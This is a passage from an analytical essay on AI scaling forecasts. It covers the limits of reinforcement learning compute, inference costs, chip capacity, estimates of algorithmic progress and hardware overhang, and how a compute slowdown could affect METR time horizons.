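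The usual method, GRPO, compares the score of each attempt at a problem with the average for its group of attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two successes, which are 0.75 above the average, more likely and the six failures, which are 0.25 below it, less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this training can help.

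Reinforcement learning also gives the model sparse feedback. Pretraining corrects the model after every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may write 10,000 tokens and get a single score. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that a FLOP of reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information as a FLOP of pretraining.

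### How a model spends longer on a problem

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model write out its intermediate steps before answering. It can also draft an answer, criticise it and revise it, or make many attempts and keep the most common answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Ord compared pretraining to an employee's education and inference to the time the employee gets for a job. A report that took 1,000 minutes should be better than one that took ten.

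The model described above, with 100 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. That takes one H100 a fifth of a second at its rated speed. Ord found that an early reasoning model could make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer than its base model's. An answer 30 times longer would take the H100 six seconds, but 200 million such answers would use as much compute as the training run. Long reasoning therefore adds little expense to a benchmark with a few hundred questions, but a company with hundreds of millions of users has to pay for it every day.

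### The arithmetic of catching up

If reinforcement learning uses r times as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

The last column of the table assumes that pretraining stays the same size while total training compute grows fourfold a year.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | Growth in total training compute | Time needed |
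|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold | 3 weeks |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold | 5 months |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold | 15 months |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2-fold | 19 months |

If a developer's reinforcement learning uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold to match pretraining less than doubles total training compute. Reinforcement learning then uses half of the total, so its share can at most double. Beyond that doubling, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as total training compute.

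xAI may have reached equality first, since a chart it showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the two were about the same size. Ord doubted that October that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had got there. In February 2026 he guessed that roughly one tenfold increase remained before they did, and that they had enough compute for another one after it.

### Ord's case for a slowdown

Ord also argues that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance only a little. OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more of it. A chart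 for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, shows roughly the same trend, with four tenfold increases taking the score from 26 to 88 percent.

Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Two estimates he cites suggest that getting the same gain from inference would take about 1,000 times more. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so its compute would have to grow a millionfold. If it starts with as much compute as pretraining, total training compute would grow about 500,000-fold, which Ord rounds up to a million. At fourfold growth a year, the 500,000-fold increase would take nine and a half years, while a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a little over three.

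That leaves longer reasoning, which developers pay for again with every use. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord imagines that transformative AI requires two more steps of the size that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. If longer reasoning had to supply both, a system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000. The 1,000-fold figure implies a millionfold increase in inference for two steps, but a model that achieved them through pretraining would also cost more to run. By the Chinchilla rule, pretraining with 10,000 times more compute would produce a model about 100 times larger, and so about 100 times more expensive to run. Dividing the millionfold increase by 100 gives the 10,000-fold difference in cost.

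In February 2026, Ord told readers of his series on AI scaling that he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027 rather than in 2026. He thought the remaining room in reinforcement learning and a wave of new data centres would keep progress going for a while, and that benchmarks ignoring cost might not show the slowdown. His claim is that growth in compute might contribute about half as much to progress as before, unless somebody found a new way to scale.

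### How well does the case hold up?

The most detailed reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's o1 charts had no numbers on their horizontal axes, and Ord had to estimate each slope from only a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

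If developers doubled the slope that Ord measured, a GPT-sized step would need a thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute instead of a millionfold one. If total compute grew fourfold a year, that step would take four and a half years instead of nine and a half. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of training costs, so early charts may well understate what developers can now do.

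Ord's exchange rate, under which 10,000 times more reinforcement learning is worth 100 times more inference, probably holds only between models that already reason well. One reader of the series pointed out that it implies a version of Grok 4 with almost no reinforcement learning should match the finished model when it runs 100 times longer. This is doubtful, because learning to use a long chain of thought is much of what reinforcement learning provides. Epoch AI adds that models trained with reinforcement learning can do tasks that no amount of inference made possible before.

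Whether customers will pay for longer reasoning depends partly on how much long tasks are worth. If a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, revenue can't keep up with costs that rise faster than task length. But a finished project may be worth far more than its two halves would be separately. Customers have been willing to pay so far, with OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripling in the first eight months of 2026.

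### Does this training create abilities or only elicit them?

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model more reliable at things it can already do, extra compute stops helping once the trained model reaches the ceiling set by the base model. Nesov takes this possibility seriously in *Slowdown After 2028*, noting that one team brought ordinary models to a level comparable with models trained by reinforcement learning just by having them imitate 1,000 examples of reasoning. So few examples seem unlikely to have taught the models much that they didn't already have.

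Nesov's other evidence comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), who measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better when k was small, but their base models overtook them between 8 and 400 attempts. Changing the details of GRPO hardly moved the crossing point, and with further training it came after fewer attempts. If the base model's score at that point is an upper limit for the trained model, as Nesov suggests it might be, more reinforcement learning can't raise the limit.

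A hypothetical example shows how a base model can overtake its trained version when both get many attempts at each problem. Suppose the base model has a 1 percent chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and reinforcement learning turns it into a model that always solves 70 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 70 percent however many attempts it gets. The base model scores 1 − 0.99^k after k attempts, which passes 70 percent at 120 attempts and reaches 98 percent at 400. The trained model is much more useful, but it has lost the ability to solve some of the problems. The base model's successes after many attempts may also be worth little, since some could be lucky guesses and outside a test there is often no way to tell which attempt is right.

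Later work is divided. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does create new abilities, by improving small steps that the base model can already do and combining them into chains of reasoning it lacked. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99 percent, the model completes the proof more than one time in three. This is in practice a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step.

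This would partly reconcile the two sides, since a base model could catch up within a few hundred attempts on short problems and still have no realistic chance on long ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests rival explanations by intervening on one trained model's base model as it works on hard competition problems. According to its subtitle, the gain comes from "a few decisions the base model would not make". This finding falls between the two positions, but one trained model is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

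Games show that reinforcement learning can create abilities in principle, since AlphaZero surpassed every human player by playing against itself. When Nesov wrote in 2025, nobody had publicly shown that it can do this for language models. He expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

### How quickly inference gets cheaper

Longer reasoning may be expensive at first, but the price of a given ability soon falls. Developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach them to reason in fewer words and run them on better chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27 percent took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given ability generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold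 a year.

A later Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured a faster fall in price, of about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which cost $0.30 a question on a test of doctoral-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for $0.0004 a question. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the price of a new level of performance falls by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year.

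If a new ability needs 30 times as much inference, its cost returns to the old level in 16 months if inference prices fall 13-fold a year, and in about 25 months if they fall 5-fold. This answers only part of Ord's worry, because anyone who wants the newest ability still has to pay the high initial price. Ord never claimed that inference would stay expensive, and said that falling prices would determine how quickly advanced AI spread through society.

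The benchmark figures probably overstate what users save. Developers may train models for well-known tests, and small models that imitate large ones do disproportionately well on them. Users also don't always switch when a cheaper suitable model appears. Part of the early fall in price may happen because competitors catch up and the developer can no longer charge extra for a scarce model, which doesn't free any chips.

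### How much reasoning the world's chips can support

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Memory largely explains the difference. Many users can share one fetch of a model's parameters, but each task needs its own record, so long tasks quickly use up memory capacity and bandwidth. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which handle these demands much better than their predecessors, provided 73 percent of agent capacity but only half of peak computing capacity.

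*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the study, gives reasons not to extrapolate this rate. Replacing an H200 chip with a GB300 increases estimated inference capacity eightfold, but the next upgrade, to Nvidia's VR200, should increase it only about 2.2-fold. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth in the total was already likely to slow. In a check with one large model, real throughput was about half the estimate. Still, hardware that runs agents faster also helps reinforcement learning, because a model has to generate each attempt before a checker can grade it.

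Demand for AI computing may grow faster than capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's Blackwell chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model when each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when each contained 128,000. It projected that capacity to run a fixed model would grow 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators suggest that demand is growing about tenfold. If those rates continue, longer reasoning will increasingly compete with additional users for the same chips, and access to the best models will become more expensive even as older abilities get cheaper.

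### How the forecasts compare with 2026

Progress on benchmarks had not visibly slowed by late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Its score of 174 was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Gains from reinforcement learning therefore did not fade within a year of Ord's October 2025 essay. This doesn't contradict Ord's forecast, because he expected the slowdown to start in 2027, and because the score doesn't measure how much inference the model used.

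Nesov wrote that there was no public evidence of reinforcement learning generalising far beyond competition mathematics and coding. Mathematicians now seem to find AI useful in research. Epoch AI found that 25 percent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, with 6 percent crediting it with a substantial research contribution. This is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only improves competition skills, but newer systems may also have better base models, and the survey can't separate the two causes.

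Gains on work that is hard to check are less certain. A November 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page describes tests of six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The result is consistent with Ord's warning that benchmarks have become less representative of general ability, because developers concentrate reinforcement learning on tasks they can check and care about. But one round of tests can't show whether the models are improving more slowly at ordinary work than on benchmarks.

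## How much more could better algorithms get from existing hardware?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed for a fixed result. If that requirement falls threefold a year, it halves about every seven and a half months. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024 and 4 × 10^22 in 2028. By 2028, a cluster not upgraded since 2023 could do training that would have taken 243 such clusters in 2023.

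The algorithmic overhang is the gain that undiscovered methods could still get from existing hardware. Some of the most important past methods helped far more at large scale, so future methods may help less on today's chips than on the larger clusters of the future. If so, the overhang is smaller than the trend implies when extrapolated, which is a 243-fold gain from five more years of threefold annual progress.

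### Why the estimates differ

The 44-fold gain in image classifiers that Cotra relied on came from Hernandez and Brown, who measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend heavily on the chosen performance target. If the target is easy, early models can reach it with a little more compute, so algorithms look unimportant. If it is hard, early models might need an almost unlimited amount, so algorithms appear to account for nearly all the progress.

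The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to fit scaling laws that allow for progress over time. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, or fell almost threefold a year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

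In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews the later estimates. The highest come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3x | 2x to 40x |
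| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Scher, December 2025 | 16x or 57x | 2x to 200x |

(The range for Ho and colleagues comes from a later recalculation with more data. Scher's is the 80 percent interval around his forecast of 20-fold for the following year.)

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while the later ones use benchmark scores and so include some gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training. The results also depend on statistical choices. The December 2025 study from Epoch AI gives sixfold with its main method, tenfold when it compares models directly and 20-fold with a simpler regression. The 2024 model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated rate of progress by as much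 as a factor of nine.

For several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached each level with less training compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in training compute a year, and an average using his own weights was 57-fold. That average depends heavily on one level, where the line through six models released over seven months gives a 30,000-fold fall a year. Without that level, the same weights give about 25-fold. In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic who called the method unreliable still predicted a 13-fold fall over the next year at one level, which Scher also thought quite likely.

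A simpler comparison gives a lower figure of two- to fivefold progress a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho guesses that progress is tenfold a year counting all kinds of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. The evidence supports progress of several-fold a year much better than it supports any particular number.

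### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher measured how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing result with less compute. Unlike the first developer, they know the result is possible and can often distil the earlier model, which means training a smaller one on its outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability using 3 percent of its training compute. But somebody had to train the original first, and distilling it doesn't help its developer surpass it.

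Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the largest training run a developer can afford. It is harder to measure than catch-up progress because nobody trains an enormous model with ten-year-old methods for comparison. Frontier progress matters most for whether existing hardware could produce transformative AI. Catch-up progress matters more for how many organisations could afford to copy a system once somebody has built it.

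*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that frontier models improved mainly because training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while better methods, whether shared or private, helped only modestly. Those methods had their largest effects on cheaper models below the frontier. Multiplying the growth in frontier compute by Scher's 16-fold or 57-fold figure would therefore probably overstate the growth in effective compute.

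### Gains that grow with scale

The strongest evidence against a large hidden reserve comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the gains that Ho and colleagues had measured, which they put at 22,000-fold. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, though multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold.

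They found most of the missing progress by increasing the compute. After 2017, transformers, which process a whole passage in parallel, replaced LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers increased efficiency 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and text, which also matters more in large runs, gave a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else gave 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years.

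The scaling law introduced earlier shows why an advantage can grow. Suppose an old method's removable error falls as C^(−b₁) and a new method's as C^(−b₂), with b₂ larger. The compute saved by switching is then proportional to

C^(1 − b₁/b₂).

If b₁ is three-quarters of b₂, the saving grows as the fourth root of compute, so 10,000 times more compute makes it ten times larger. If training runs grow fourfold a year, the saving grows 1.4-fold a year even if nobody invents anything. A study that compares each year's models with the old method would count this growth as algorithmic progress. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of growing mixture-of-experts models improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because those are half as efficient at every scale.

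With the exponents above, the largest run that existing chips can support therefore limits a new method's advantage today. Even a run on OpenAI's whole fleet, 13 times the size of Grok 4's training run, would make the advantage only 1.9 times larger than at Grok 4's scale. Any larger advantage would require more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which capability depends on whichever is smaller, the quality of the algorithms or the training compute. A better algorithm then adds nothing beyond what the available compute can use.

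Gundlach and colleagues' numbers are uncertain, however. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and Ho calls the extrapolation to frontier models heroic. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the 352-fold figure considerably, and few researchers have tuned LSTMs for large runs. Gundlach and colleagues' total is also 6.5 times smaller than the one they set out to explain. Their finding that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs is more convincing than their estimate of the effect's size, because earlier work on speech models also found this pattern.

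The bias towards scale may also partly reflect what researchers were looking for, since laboratories with rapidly growing budgets want methods that work in large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that if compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

### Gains from data and engineering

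Ho also argues that scale can't explain all progress, since capabilities improved in the past year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely reason. Beren Millidge makes this case more generally in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, where he objects to calling all progress that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic".

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models with each combination of the public methods and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, at 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. Using the newest of both gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Data improvements work on existing hardware, but Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help large models less. Most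 of their datasets were also selected from the same web archive, and developers can't keep getting gains indefinitely by selecting its best data. Patel and Han also think that many new methods were valuable mainly because they made much larger runs possible, for instance by preventing training from breaking down.

Faster software has a clearer limit. If a training run uses 40 percent of its chips' rated speed, perfect engineering could make it at most 2.5 times as fast. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, discusses such limits in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and estimates that better learning algorithms, not counting the transformer itself, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018.

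Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, almost 600 times the $73 it cost to train nanochat. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. The split is a guess, but it shows how a large total reduction can include fairly little progress in learning algorithms.

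Changes made after pretraining may offer more. Ho's review cites estimates that individual changes usually improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and that early reasoning models gained about as much on some tests as they would have from tenfold more pretraining. Most of these methods need little extra training, so they are the clearest case of capability that existing hardware could already have supported, but they often increase the compute needed to run a model.

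### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess allows a more direct test, because anyone can run a new program on an old machine. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke asked how early a computer could have beaten the world champion if its programmers had known what programmers know now. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. By hippke's estimate, the modern program Stockfish would play at the same level on a 486-DX4, a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994.

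The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives Stockfish 8 an Elo rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware and still about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop. A player rated 400 points above another should score about ten points for each one the other scores. hippke concludes that chess had a hardware overhang of about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, and expects future algorithms to use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better.

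The result shows that a large overhang is possible. For years before 1997, people owned machines that could have played at Kasparov's level, but nobody knew how to program them to do it. However, an algorithmic improvement of 100 to 1,000 times over the 23 years to 2020 is only 1.2 to 1.35 times a year, much slower than the estimates for language models.

The analogy is limited because the study measures the compute needed to play a game, while the limit on AI so far has mostly been the compute needed to train a model. The study also doesn't show that programmers in 1994 could have found the better algorithms with the computers they had. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most such discoveries come from trial and error, which would have required too much computing for older machines. If so, those machines could have run the better algorithms,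 but programmers couldn't have found them until hardware improved.

The choice of program also matters, because some of the progress in chess consists of adapting programs to bigger computers. For a fair comparison, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes pairing each machine with the software that suits it best. hippke found that neural-network chess programs lose more strength on slow hardware than classical ones do. Today's AI also uses neural networks, so the factor of 100 to 1,000 is more likely to be too high for it than too low.

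### A brain-like method on today's chips

All these estimates concern improvements to methods that already work, but Byrnes expects the decisive gain to come from a method nobody has found yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different, brain-like kind of AI will, using very little hardware.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The whole brain's design has to fit in a small genome, yet the brain let people invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution prepared them for. So a fairly simple algorithm that learns almost anything must exist, and neuroscientists don't yet understand it. He thinks that language models instead get most of their ability from imitating human writing, which gives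 quick results but makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know.

He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system of this kind, using a thousandth of the training compute of 2022's language models. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his system would take 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s could do that in just over three weeks at their rated speed. If a brain needs 20 years to learn as much, his figure implies that it performs about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's most plausible range. His earlier post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's own computation as an upper bound on what a machine would need.

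If Byrnes is right, the overhang would be enormous. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could in theory run about 600 million such systems. Together, those chips do as much arithmetic in one second as training one system would take, although no real training run could be split up that finely. This is overhang as AI Impacts defined it, so training language models on every available chip wouldn't use it up. Byrnes expects somebody to find the new method in 5 to 25 years, and the date depends far more on research into learning algorithms than on hardware. Once the method exists but still seems irrelevant, he thinks reaching superintelligence might take 30 person-years of work or less, and at most about two calendar years.

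One objection is that somebody would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes replies that people sometimes miss simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, for a long time, and that a hard problem can have a short solution. This is a fair answer to the claim that the method can't exist, but it gives little reason to expect the method within 25 years instead of 100.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objects in a comment on the essay that inventions rarely work well at first. He expects the first version to be weak and inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. Developers would run it on large clusters and might combine it with language models. He therefore expects a much larger cluster to be automating big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence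 on a gaming card. He points out that chess and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human skill. He estimates that even AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play.

Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if something were slow to fix, and he can't see what that would be. He argues that once researchers understand the brain's algorithm in outline, 100,000 existing neuroscience papers could supply the details. He also reads the history of language models as evidence that people quickly get close to the best an approach can do. Greenblatt thinks improving the algorithm's efficiency would be the slow part. Past progress supports Greenblatt somewhat more. The transformer was a sudden change of method, as Byrnes would expect, but developers took years to build up to training runs large enough to get most of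 its benefit.

But Greenblatt's version might not need new hardware. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a human lifetime takes about 10^24 FLOP, so Greenblatt's version would need 1,000 times that, or 10^27 FLOP, which is only twice the compute used to train Grok 4. A single large data centre could already do that. At the top of Carlsmith's most plausible range, the same system would need 200 times Grok 4's compute, more than all the AI chips of 2025 could have done in a three-and-a-half-month run. For most of that range, the objection implies that brain-like AI would arrive more gradually, but there would still be an overhang.

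Existing chips might also be poorly suited to a brain-like method. GPUs are fastest when they do the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, while a brain has many irregular connections and keeps its memory close to where it computes. A method that depended on these features could leave most of a GPU idle. Byrnes agrees that GPUs aren't ideal but expects them to work well enough after some software engineering, which researchers would probably do early because it would speed up their experiments. If GPUs were 100 times less efficient than he assumes, the chips sold by 2025 could still run about 6 million human-level systems.

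## How much would slower compute growth delay AI capability?

If computing power grows more slowly after about 2028, training runs will grow more slowly too, and researchers will have less hardware for testing new methods. To estimate the resulting delay in years, forecasters need a measure of capability that has risen steadily alongside compute. Most use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

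### How METR measures time horizons

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats the method as a form of item-response theory, which test designers use to place people and questions on one scale.

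The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which moved the measurements to a larger set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
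| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

In METR's original data, which began in 2019, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. On the new tasks, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Some of the faster pace since 2024 comes from the change of tasks, since the old tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days over the same period. The recent doubling time is often rounded to four months.

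In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates, at 16 hours or more, and warned that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks. By mid-August it had added no other model. Only 31 of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those; the other times are estimates. Longer tasks also cost more to write and to time, so the measurement gets harder as the models improve.

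The tasks are also more self-contained and easier to score than most jobs. A computer can score them, and they need no knowledge of a particular company or project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. These differences matter less for measuring growth in AI capability than for predicting which jobs AI could take over.

### From compute to time horizon

The main attempt to link horizons to compute is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker published in November 2025. They begin with

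Y = F(AC)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. AC is therefore effective compute, and F is whatever function turns it into a time horizon. If 1 percent more effective compute always makes the horizon γ percent longer, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

Growth rate here means the logarithmic rate, measured in doublings per year. If compute quadruples every year, it doubles twice a year, so halving its growth rate means it doubles once a year.

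Algorithms improve because researchers test ideas, which takes experimental compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, A speeds up or slows down until A^β grows exactly as fast as E^λ. After that,

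growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, substituting this into the equation for Y gives

growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × g.

The factors multiplying g are constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker infer from this that γ is constant.

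They estimate γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, compute that grows fourfold a year makes the horizon double every 6.8 months, close to METR's original trend. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes 13.6 months to double. (This is a rough check, because the 0.95 comes from a version of the model that also counts researchers.)

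The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time horizon depends only on training compute and algorithms. Inference compute and shortages of data have no separate effect.
- Experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Research labour, human or AI, is never the limit, which is why the model can't produce a software intelligence explosion.
- Training and experiments keep the same shares of a laboratory's research compute.
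- Algorithmic progress adjusts immediately when the growth of compute changes.
- After 2025, the horizon responds to effective compute just as it did before.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also relax the assumption about labour. They give researchers two-thirds of the weight in producing new ideas, and let staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because compute also acts directly through larger training runs, regardless of who does the research. If the fall in investment that slows compute growth also slows hiring, the reduction is again 50 percent. The calculation doesn't cover the case where AI workers multiply much faster than human staff, which could give a very different result.

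### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, a family of models that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line on a plot of log time horizon against log training compute, and the slope should be the same for every family. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally would.

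This gave 30 data points. After each combination of model family and benchmark got its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same text, which left the larger models with less text per parameter. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the R² to 0.949. The models METR tracks have probably kept the ratio of text to parameters steadier.

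The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, which is impressive for such a simple rule, but it comes from only two model families. It tests only the link from effective compute to time horizon. It can't test the more doubtful claim that experimental compute sets the pace of algorithmic progress, because the models all use the same algorithms.

Even after the correction, γ may fall as compute rises. A curve that allows for this fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and forecasts much longer delays, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

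### How long the delays could be

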